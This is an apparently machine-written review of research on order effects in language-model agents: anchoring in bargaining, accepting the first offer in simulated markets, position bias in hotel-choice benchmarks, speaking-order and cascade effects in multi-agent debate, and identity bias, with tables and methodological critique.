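Suppose the seller opens at 60, the buyer counters with 30, and each later offer is the midpoint of the previous two. The next offers are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and the series approaches 40. If the seller opens at 90 and the buyer still replies with 30, the series approaches 50. Under this rule, the opening offer affects the final price, but the reply counts twice as much.

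Buyers tended to get the better deal. In games with a production cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60, most pairs of models agreed on a price below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 paid 41 on average. But the buyer always moved second in these games, so the results can't separate the effect of being the buyer from that of moving second.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) varied the opening offer in negotiations over a camera. The seller opened at $550 or $520, or the buyer made the first offer. The table shows the average final price in dollars for three older Gemini models acting as the buyer.

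| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 reduced the final price by $5 to $15. Letting the buyer open reduced it further for the two Pro models, by $9.50 and $20.70, but raised it by $9.60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Oh and colleagues describe this as a potential first-mover advantage for the buyer. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the test covered only one product and one of the three models showed the opposite effect. Opening can also hurt a buyer that starts too high, because it offers more than it needed to.

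Human buyers normally raise their offers as they bargain, but some models bid below their own opening offer. In one negotiation, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, then $475 and $450, and later returned to $480 before the two sides agreed.

### When an opening offer should matter

Opening offers can carry information that a sensible negotiator would use, so a final price that moves with the opening price isn't proof of bias. To judge whether a model overreacts, we need to know how a rational player would respond to the same offer.

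*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides such a standard for a supply-chain negotiation. The buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and delay makes the deal less valuable to both. The standard is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side correctly updates its beliefs from the other's offers and, given those beliefs, couldn't do better by changing its strategy.

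In the main experiment, nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each bargained against themselves in a total of 2,160 negotiations. The buyer opened in half of these.

| | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the gains, models | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Buyer's share of the gains, equilibrium | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Rounds to agreement, models | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Rounds to agreement, equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.50 |

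In the equilibrium, opening is worth about four percentage points to the buyer. The models show a gap of 1.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which is consistent with both no effect and the full four points. Of the variation in shares that the design could explain, the patience assigned to each side accounted for 90% and who opened for approximately 0%. The choice of model also made a large difference. The buyer kept 91.4% of the gains when Qwen3-Max played both sides, and 37.9% when GPT-5.2 did.

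Buyers got more than their equilibrium share, by 7.0 points when they opened and 9.7 points when the seller did. If their advantage came from speaking first, it should have disappeared when the seller opened.

The models also took about three rounds whether the buyer or the seller opened, although rational players would finish sooner on average if the buyer opened. A rational buyer that opens reveals its demand through the quantity it requests, so the seller can accept at once. If the seller opens, some buyers have to make a counteroffer first.

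In the same experiment, the effect of buyers' information about demand could be mistaken for anchoring. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.911. This mostly reflects the difference between two types of buyer, since a buyer that can sell more should order more. Buyers expecting high demand opened at 77.8 units on average and settled at 74.3, while buyers expecting low demand opened at 41.6 and settled at 41.9. Among buyers of the same type, the correlation dropped to 0.349 for high demand and 0.310 for low demand.

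The payments give stronger evidence of anchoring. When Liang and Xu separated the types, the correlation between the opening and the result fell only from 0.862 to 0.687 for one type and 0.628 for the other. These figures may still overstate anchoring because they combine nine models and four levels of patience, and differences in either could shift both the opening and the result.

Pooling different types of buyer can also hide an effect. When the seller opened, the correlation between opening and final quantity was 0.164 across all buyers, but 0.435 for high-demand buyers and 0.269 for low-demand buyers. The sellers didn't know the buyer's type and proposed about 60 units on average. The final quantity then moved towards what the buyer needed, which masked the influence of the opening.

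The correlation of 0.716 in the GPT-4 price negotiations has the same weakness. The sellers' costs varied, and a seller with a cost of 40 has good reason to ask for more and settle for more than one with a cost of 20, so such a correlation would appear even without bias. The camera negotiations avoid this problem by changing only the opening price. But a buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost may still reasonably take a higher asking price as a sign of a higher cost.

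A cleaner test would set the opening price at random, tell the buyer so, and check whether the final price still followed it. Bianchi and colleagues found clear evidence of irrational bargaining another way, by giving GPT-4 buyers a valuation about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers offered more than the seller's asking price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for buyers with an ordinary valuation. No belief about the seller's costs could justify such an offer. Telling GPT-4 to be self-interested made no significant difference.

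### Taking the first proposal in a market

A buyer can compare offers from several sellers if it waits for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated market to study how agents behave in this position. Each customer's agent is instructed to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with their agents, receives formal proposals and pays for one.

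In the reported conditions, these agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The multiple is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a rate close to zero, and for GPT-4.1 with contractors it was only 4.5. Several of the published rates, including 13.3%, 60% and 66.7%, are multiples of one fifteenth, so each condition may have had as few as 15 purchases. The preference for the first proposal is still clear, because it appeared in every model tested.

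The order of the search results had a much weaker effect. When three identical businesses differed only in their place in the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each place about equally often. Qwen3 4B, however, strongly favored the last place, choosing the third business in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

GPT-4.1 treated all positions in a list of search results evenly but still favoured the proposal that arrived first. A search result puts all three names in the prompt at once, whereas proposals arrive one by one and the agent can pay before it has seen the others. Arrival order therefore works like speaking order. If the agent waited for all three proposals, the only order that could still influence its choice would be the order in which they were presented.

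Accepting the first proposal can be reasonable. If all offers are equally good, waiting gains nothing, and if waiting has drawbacks, an acceptable offer now may be better than a slightly cheaper one later. But the agent's task was to find the lowest price, and it can't determine whether the offers are equal without comparing them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents are *satisficing*, or settling for the first option that is good enough.

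Another result in the same study suggests that the agents do not ignore price. When the search returned only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement, which a buyer that ignored price should not be able to do. The agents may do some of their comparing before any formal proposal arrives, since they can ask about prices in ordinary messages.

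A strong preference for the first proposal rewards businesses for speed instead of value. Suppose a contractor earns $10 on each sale and faces customers that behave like GPT-4.1. If its proposal arrives third, the contractor makes the sale 13.3% of the time and earns $1.33 per enquiry. If its proposal arrives first, it makes the sale 60% of the time and earns $6.00. The contractor could therefore spend any amount less than $4.67 per enquiry to move from third to first and still earn more. A slow business gains little by cutting its price, because the cut helps only with customers that look at its offer before they pay someone else.

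The preference may also help explain why a wider search made customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents given a long list contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them. But most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned, so they may instead have picked worse ones from the longer list.

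A marketplace could reduce the incentive to be fast by collecting proposals for a fixed time and delivering them together in random order. The agent would then receive an ordinary list, which the larger models in this study handled well.

### Listing order as a first hurdle for shopping agents

The order of options in a list strongly affects some models' choices, and a study of what an agent prefers to buy has to rule this out first. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, calls position the "gateway test". The benchmark gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, based on 179 real properties, and presented each choice again with the options swapped. The *first-shown rate* is how often a model picks whichever of the two hotels came first. A model that chooses only by the hotels' features scores 50%, because each hotel comes first once, and a model that always takes the first option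 scores 100%.

Kireyev set 15% to 85% as the acceptable range for how often a model picks the first hotel, and five small models exceeded it. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each picked the first hotel 88.2% of the time, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, Mistral 7B 99.5%, and Llama 3.2 1B every time.

Whoever orders the listings would control nearly all of these models' bookings. Some smaller models passed, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, so size doesn't fully explain the results.

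For the other 23 models, a statistical model separates the effect of position from the effect of price and quality. In a choice between hotels A and B, with A listed first, the probability of choosing A is

Pr(A) = σ(*c* + *f*(*p*A) − *f*(*p*B) + (*x*A − *x*B) · γ)

*p* is a hotel's price, *f* describes how the price affects its appeal, *x* contains its other features, and γ contains the weight of each feature. The function σ converts the total into a probability. If the hotels are equally attractive, only *c* remains, so *c* measures the preference for the first position. Since every pair appears in both orders, *c* captures any constant preference for one position, and that preference doesn't distort the weights for price and quality.

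The correction makes it possible to estimate what a model prefers, but a customer still gets the hotel the model books. If a model picks the first-shown option at a rate of *r* when a two-option task is shown in both orders, its answer changes with the order in at least |2*r* − 1| of the pairs. Mistral-Nemo 12B passed the test with a rate of 80.7%. If that rate applies to the two-option tasks, order decided its booking in at least 61% of the pairs. Several Qwen3 models scored around 20%, a preference for the later option that implies changes in about 60% of pairs or more. The larger Gemma 3 models scored between 56% and 66%, which implies changes in at least 12% to 32%. The hotels' features therefore have some influence on a model that passes the test, but order may have more.

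A rate near 50% can also be misleading, because a model that chooses at random will produce it. Qwen3 0.6B almost always chose the first hotel at temperature 0. At 0.7, which adds randomness, it chose the first hotel 52.2% of the time, but its choices had almost nothing to do with price or quality. The other four models that failed still picked the first hotel at least 89% of the time.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out a related problem. If a test shows each of two products first equally often, a model that always takes the first option will choose each product exactly half the time. Unless the experimenter also records the position of the chosen product, this model looks like a buyer that considers the products equally good.

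They also propose a way to express such biases in money. They ask a model to choose between two products that match in price, rating and specifications, but add a sales message such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps. The message's *price-equivalent* is the smallest price increase at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time.

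The method also measures the effect of order by finding how much more the first-listed product can cost before it loses its advantage. This separates a seller's influence from a platform's, because the seller writes the sales message and the platform decides which product appears first. The test shows the product with the message first in half of the trials so that order doesn't distort the message's measured value. Buecheler and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices, and the same model had failed the hotel test.

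Both tests show a model all its options at once, so they can measure whether the order of a list biases its choice, but not whether it would wait for a second offer. A shopping agent that has to collect its own offers needs a separate test in which proposals arrive at different times and the best one sometimes comes last.

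## Speaking order in debate

Two studies of debate found different order effects, which can both be right because the studies changed different kinds of order. Xu and colleagues changed the order in which agents wrote and found that an agent has more influence when it speaks first. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the order in which agents read the answers and found that the last answer has the most influence.

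### One strong agent and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues put two copies of a weaker model into a sequential debate with one stronger model. In their ten teams, the strong agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weak pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small or Ministral 14B. Each team debated 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds, once with the strong agent speaking first and once with it speaking last. The team's answer was the majority answer in the final round.

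Each model also answered every question alone. Let *S* be the strong model's solo answer, *W* the weak model's solo answer and *F* the final answer of the debate. Among the questions where *S* and *W* differ, the strong agent's *influence* is

influence = *n*(*F* = *S*) / [*n*(*F* = *S*) + *n*(*F* = *W*)]

where *n* counts debates. The measure leaves out every question on which the two models already agreed, and every debate that ended on an answer neither had given alone. About 45% of the questions remain. Influence takes no account of whether the winning answer is correct, so the study reports accuracy separately, over all questions.

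| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
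| Average | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

In all 40 combinations of team and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, though the gap ranged from 0.1 to 58.5 percentage points. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and equal in two. Order mattered least for algebra, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation more easily than a claim of fact.

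Speaking order also mattered less when the strong model was much better than its partners. The strong models scored 21 points higher on average than the weak ones when they worked alone. For each additional point of difference, the influence lost by speaking last shrank by about 0.4 points.

In one debate, the agents had to say what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, and the weaker Flash Lite chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, both weak agents spoke first and gave their usual answer. The strong agent then adopted that answer and justified it without mentioning the shaft's diameter. The weak agents therefore never saw the correct answer, and all three agents kept the wrong one to the end.

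Economists call this kind of sequence an *information cascade*. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each agent has some private evidence and hears the reports of the agents before it. If the first two reports match, the third agent should repeat them regardless of its own evidence, and so should every later agent.

That reasoning is weaker in these debates because the two weak agents are copies of one model, and the second has read the first one's answer, so its agreement adds little evidence. The strong agent's answer is also more likely to be right than theirs. But the strong agent's prompt contains neither of these facts, so it has no direct basis for weighing their agreement.

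*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a far more extreme pattern in chains of agents that assess an application one after another. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The paper interprets this as a cascade in which the first decision passes down the chain unchanged. But large models would also agree if each reached the same decision independently, and distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing how each model answers alone. Xu and colleagues make that comparison in their debates, where the strong agent's answer still won 59% of the disputes when it spoke last.

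The name "first-speaker bias" may also be too specific. A strong agent that speaks last loses the first turn, but it also reads two answers that usually match before giving its own. The experimenters never put it in the middle, where it would lose the first turn but read only one answer. If its influence there were close to 80%, the agreeing pair would be the main problem, whereas if it were close to 59%, losing the first turn would matter more.

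### The same answers in a different order

Zhang and colleagues studied simultaneous debate. In their main experiment, ten copies of one model each solved a problem alone, then read the solutions and updated their answers. The researchers compared four ways of ordering the solutions: fixed, random, correct ones first ("Truth First") and correct ones last ("Truth Last"). The last two require an answer key, so they can be used to measure bias but not to solve new problems.

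Putting correct solutions last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B from 41.2% to 64.0% on logical deduction and from 25.2% to 48.0% on a geometric shapes task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B improved from 65.2% to 89.6% on the shapes task. Stronger models gained much less. GPT-4o mini went from 87.2% to 90.4% on logical deduction, and Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%.

One sentence in the paper describes Truth First as the significantly better order. This is almost certainly an error, because the figures and stated conclusions all show that Truth Last is better, and a later passage calls Truth First less accurate.

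A second experiment shows the effect more clearly. For each of three logic puzzles, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 wrong solutions and showed them to Qwen2.5 7B in different orders. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the model answered correctly once all 80 solutions were in the prompt.

| Puzzle | Correct solutions first, wrong last | Wrong solutions first, correct last | Alternating, ending on a wrong one |
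|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of seven vehicles | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of seven fruits | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Positions of seven books | 2% | 78% | 14% |

The evidence for each answer was the same in every column, but when all the solutions on one side came last, the order nearly always decided the result. The later group could win even if it was smaller than the earlier one. When the prompt already contained 40 correct solutions, adding 9 wrong ones was enough to make the correct answer lose more than half the runs for the vehicles, compared with 12 for the fruits and 7 for the books.

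Very short lists could be just as sensitive. In the vehicles puzzle, one correct solution followed by one wrong one led to the correct answer in 6% of runs. Adding another correct solution at the end raised this to 94%, and adding another wrong one lowered it to 4%. The fruit puzzle was more stable, at 78%, 100% and 60% for the same three lists. These results show how large such swings can get, but not how common they are, because they come from only three puzzles and a small model from 2024.

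### How both results can hold

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every solution was complete before any agent read another's work, so they measured the effect of presentation order. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of speaking order, which also changes what later agents write.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* distinguishes a cascade from an agent simply yielding to a majority that an experimenter has written into its prompt. A cascade also needs feedback, in which one agent's response becomes part of what the next agent reads. Sequential debate has this feedback from the second contribution onwards.

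A preference for later messages can add to a first-speaker advantage once another agent has copied the opening answer. Suppose the strong agent opens with answer B and the first weak agent, having read it, also chooses B. The second weak agent then sees B in both the first and last messages. If it gives extra weight to the last message, it is more likely to choose the first speaker's answer.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it. The studies also used different models and different numbers of agents and rounds, and one tracked a strong model's answer while the other tracked correct answers.

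Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, explain that the effect of speaking order can't be tested by swapping the speeches in a finished sequential debate. Later speeches respond to earlier ones, so the swapped transcript is incoherent.

A better experiment would run the debate live, with agents speaking in turn, but show each agent the earlier messages in random order and without turn numbers. The experimenter would record when each agent spoke and where each message appeared in each prompt. If writing order explains the first result, the strong agent should keep most of its 21-point advantage from speaking first, regardless of the shuffling. If agents mainly follow the text nearest the end of the prompt, their answers should agree with whichever message appears last.

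In another version, all three agents would write down an answer before reading anything, then speak in turn. This way, the strong agent's own answer would always be part of the debate. If the first speaker still had an advantage, unwritten answers could not be the cause.

### Opening the debate and having the last word

Speaking first also helps in one-on-one debates. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) gave two agents opposite sides of a controversial question, such as whether museums should be free, and told each to convince the other. They ran between about 700 and 4,000 debates per model. The agent that opened won about 68% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B and 58% to 62% with Mistral Small 24B, depending on which side it argued.

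They suggest two explanations. The opening argument may act as an anchor for the reply, or training may have made the models too willing to agree with whoever they are talking to. But some of the advantage is probably structural. The opener has nothing to concede to on its first turn, so its opponent gets the first opportunity to give in. If every later turn carried the same probability *c* of giving in, the opener would win a share of

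1 / (2 − *c*)

of the debates. Without any abusive language, which the study also varied, GPT-OSS debates lasted 7.69 turns on average. That implies a *c* of about 0.15 and a win rate of 54% for the opener, even if the two agents are equally stubborn.

The structural part may be larger. If *c* were constant, the variance in debate length would be about 38, but the observed variance was 4.4. The agents seem to become more likely to give in as they hear more arguments, and the second speaker always reaches any given number of arguments first. Isolating a bias would require comparing how often each agent gives in after hearing the same number of arguments.

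The advantage reversed when an outside judge chose the winner. Carro and colleagues had o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 moral and political questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The second debater could answer each of its opponent's speeches in the same round, and its opponent could not answer its final speech. The judge may also have favoured the later text, and the sequential debates can't separate these two explanations.

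When agents decide the outcome of a debate by changing their own minds, the opener's main advantage is that an early argument can shape everything that follows. The opener loses that advantage when a judge decides after reading the whole exchange, because debaters no longer have to persuade each other. The last unanswered argument then becomes more valuable.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses this last-mover advantage for idealised debaters and derives a check from it. If reversing the order of arguments greatly changes the debaters' results, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. Randomising who goes first would make such a debate fairer to the debaters, but it would not make the debate a better guide to the right answer.

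Late speakers can also do better because they know more. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents running on Qwen 3.5 9B planned a day trip and voted on one another's proposals. Each of 50 meetings ran three times, with the agents rotating through the speaking positions. When the agents' preferences conflicted at least partly, they accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Position made no significant difference when their preferences matched.

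Later speakers had already seen which proposals failed and why, which looks like a structural advantage that any competent planner would use. First speakers could make up for this by asking questions, and most of their successful proposals came after they had asked the others what they wanted. Speaking early had a different disadvantage in SpyGame, where the first player received the most votes even when all the clues were rows of dots.

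### An effect that fades

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested every speaking order in debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American. All three agents ran on Llama 3.2. They made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated each statement from 1 to 7 for how strongly the speaker agreed with a proposal, such as stricter gun laws.

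Three agents can speak in six orders. Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion (*p* = 0.00017), climate change (*p* = 0.000035) and gun violence (*p* = 0.010). The researchers report no such effect for their fourth topic, illegal immigration. These tests compare all six orders together, so they don't show whether the first position was responsible.

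The pattern over time suggests that the first speaker influenced the agents' attitudes. In the opening statements and early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

An early influence faded in the political debates but lasted in the exam debates, which may be because the tasks differed. In an exam debate, agents look for one shared answer, and once all three have adopted it they have little reason to reopen the question. Xu and colleagues chose four rounds because agreement had levelled off by then in a pilot study. The political agents did not need to agree, and their assigned personas pulled them back towards their own positions. They also had ten rounds to drift towards the views that Llama 3.2 tends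 to express, and the Republican agents did move left during most debates.

Bandaru and colleagues responded by having the neutral agent speak first in their main experiments, followed by the Republican and then the Democrat. This prevents either partisan from influencing the debate by speaking first, but the Democrat always speaks last in each round. Rotating through all six orders would have treated the two sides equally.

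### Making the strong agent less agreeable

If a strong agent loses influence because it gives in too easily, a prompt that makes it more stubborn might help. Xu and colleagues tried this with the strong agent speaking last. They gave it a personality based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology, with one trait set to high or low and the others to neutral. For low agreeableness, they told the agent to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. For high agreeableness, they told it to accommodate others and move towards a compromise.

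| Arrangement | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent last, no personality prompt | 58.83% | 66.43% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.38% | 68.08% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.76% | 61.30% |
| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.59% | 66.41% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 53.99% | 64.01% |
| Strong agent less, weak agents more agreeable | 71.43% | 67.23% |
| Strong agent first, no personality prompt | 79.84% | 68.78% |

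Making the strong agent less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.64 points. In the debate about the shaft, the less agreeable version kept its correct answer and told the weak agents that they had confused a consequence with the cause. Both changed their answers in the next round.

The personality prompt recovered a little under half of the influence that the strong agent lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Letting the strong agent speak first gave it far more influence than the prompt did and made the team slightly more accurate. Both remedies require knowing which agent is stronger, so the prompt is mainly useful when the speaking order can't be changed.

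Giving the strong agent more influence did not always make the team more accurate. Prompting the weak agents to be more agreeable increased the strong agent's influence by 3.76 points but left accuracy unchanged. Prompting both the strong and weak agents gave the strong agent the most influence of any arrangement in which it spoke last, but the team was less accurate than when only the strong agent was prompted.

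This is partly because the strong agent is often wrong too. Speaking first raised its influence by 21 points on about 45% of the questions, so it won roughly nine more disputes per hundred questions. Accuracy rose by 2.34 points, or about one more correct answer for every four extra disputes the strong agent won. In the other disputes, both answers were wrong, or a gain on one question cancelled a loss on another.

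The published results for the two strong models support this. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the stubbornness prompt raised the influence of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash by about 11 points. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 points in the teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 52.6% of questions correctly alone, and by 2.4 points in the teams with Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 72.0% correctly alone. These averages are rough because each comparison used 200 questions or fewer, but a larger gain with Gemini 3 Flash is expected, since extra influence helps a team more when the agent that gains it is right more often.

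The weak agents may also contribute something that the team loses if they defer. Even with the strong agent last, the teams scored 66.43%, compared with 62.32% for the strong models alone. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak agents add useful information. But a debate also gives the strong model four attempts at each question, and the answer format asks for the answer before the explanation, so the gain might come from reading any explanation, whoever wrote it, and then trying again. A strong model that revised its own answer four times would be a good control.

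The researchers also varied extraversion. The strong agent lost influence either way, by 3.04 points when extraversion was high and 4.14 when it was low. The weak agents lost almost four points in both cases. Receiving any personality prompt may therefore weaken an agent slightly. The baseline agents received no personality prompt, rather than a neutral one, so comparing against them can't rule this out.

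The improvement in accuracy may also depend on the prompt's wording. The researchers tested a shorter prompt, which named the trait without describing how to behave, on the team of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Of the eight personality settings, a less agreeable strong agent gave the best accuracy, at 74.17%, but the same team averaged 74.43% in the published results with no personality prompt. The shorter prompt still raised the strong agent's influence by about two points, so in this case the added influence did not improve accuracy.

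### Putting the most common answer last

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose uses the bias instead of suppressing it. Since the last solution in a prompt has the most influence, they try to put a correct one there. Without an answer key, they use agreement between agents as a guide. They call the method Multi-Agent Debate Consistency, or MADC, and score each agent *i* by

consistency(*i*) = Σ Pr(*Vᵢ* = *Vₖ*), summed over all other agents *k*

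where *Vᵢ* is the agent's current answer. For a single set of answers, this is just the number of other agents that gave the same one. A round then works as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question independently.
2. The harness counts how many other agents share each agent's answer.
3. It sorts the solutions from the least to the most shared.
4. It pastes them into the agents' prompts in that order, so that the most common answer comes last.
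5. The agents update their answers, and the harness counts and sorts again before any further round.

For example, if five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, the two agents that chose A each score 1 and the others score 0. The new order is B, C, D, A, A. The wording of the solutions and the instructions stays the same.

The table compares this method with ordinary debate and two other reference points. One is *self-consistency*, which takes the most common of several independent answers, without debate. The other is the order that puts the correct solutions last.

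| Model and task | Self-consistency | Debate | Debate with MADC | Debate, correct last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, shapes | 28.8% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
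| Qwen-Plus, shapes | 54.8% | 65.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |

MADC improved on ordinary debate in all six rows, by 0.8 to 9.6 points. It gained most where debate had made the answers worse than a simple vote. For Qwen2.5 3B and the DeepSeek model, it mostly made up that loss, but in three of those four rows self-consistency was still slightly better and required no second round. For GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus, debate already beat the vote, and the new order added at most two points.

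The method relies on agreement among the agents, so if most of them make the same mistake, it puts that mistake in the most influential position. This is probably why it falls so far short of the ideal order for Qwen2.5 3B, whose most common answer on the shapes task was wrong about 70% of the time.

MADC also needs enough agents for their agreement to be informative. With three agents running on Qwen2.5 7B, MADC scored 58.0% on shapes and ordinary debate scored 59.2%. With ten agents, MADC scored 68.4% and ordinary debate 64.8%. Three agents can only all agree, split two to one or all differ, so sorting them adds little.

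MADC requires all the answers to exist before any model reads them, so it cannot be used in sequential debate. Xu and colleagues found that the best model in a sequential debate was less influential, and its team less accurate, when it spoke last, which is how a designer might try to apply "Truth Last" there.

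## One's own answer against a peer's in debate

In a simultaneous debate nobody speaks first, so first-speaker bias can't decide the result. But each agent's prompt usually labels which answer is its own and which came from a peer, so the agent can judge an answer by whose it is, which is called identity bias. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured this bias and proposed removing it by deleting the labels.

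### Conformity and obstinacy

In their main experiment, five copies of one model answered a question independently. Each copy then read its own answer and one peer's, with the reasoning behind both, and answered again. Two rates describe what happened when the answers differed:

conformity = Pr(new answer = peer's old answer, given that the old answers differ)

obstinacy = Pr(new answer = own old answer, given that the old answers differ)

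Conformity and obstinacy can add up to less than 1, because an agent may switch to a third answer. The *gap* is conformity minus obstinacy, which is positive when agents adopt their peer's answer more often than they keep their own.

A positive gap isn't necessarily a bias, since the peer's answer may simply look better on a second reading. To separate the two, Choi and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs as an amount of mass, α, on each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total mass. Reading the two old answers adds a weight *w*(self) to the agent's own and *w*(peer) to the other. If *T* is the total mass afterwards, then

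conformity = [α(peer's answer) + *w*(peer)] / *T*

obstinacy = [α(own answer) + *w*(self)] / *T*

gap = [α(peer's answer) − α(own answer)] / *T* + [*w*(peer) − *w*(self)] / *T*

The first term of the gap is the belief part and the second is the identity part.

Suppose an agent has a belief mass of 4 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's, with weights of 1 for itself and 3 for the peer. Adding the weights gives each answer 5 out of 10, so conformity and obstinacy are both 0.5 and the gap is zero. The agent looks unbiased because the identity part of the gap, +0.2, cancels the belief part, −0.2. With equal weights of 2, its own answer would have 6 and the peer's 4, and the gap would be the belief part alone, −0.2.

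The *Identity Bias Coefficient* (IBC) is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. In the example it is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. A positive coefficient means that the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer, which Choi and colleagues call sycophancy, and a negative one means that they shift it towards its own. The subtraction measures identity bias only if deleting the labels makes the two weights equal and changes nothing else.

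### How far the labels favoured the peer

Choi and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on graduate science questions, a medical exam, sentence completion and school mathematics. The table gives the coefficient in the first round of debate.

| Model | Science | Medicine | Sentences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
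| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Eighteen of the 20 values show a bias towards the peer. Both exceptions come from Mistral 7B, and one is close to zero. Mathematics gave the lowest or nearly the lowest value for every model, which resembles the weak effect of speaking order on algebra.

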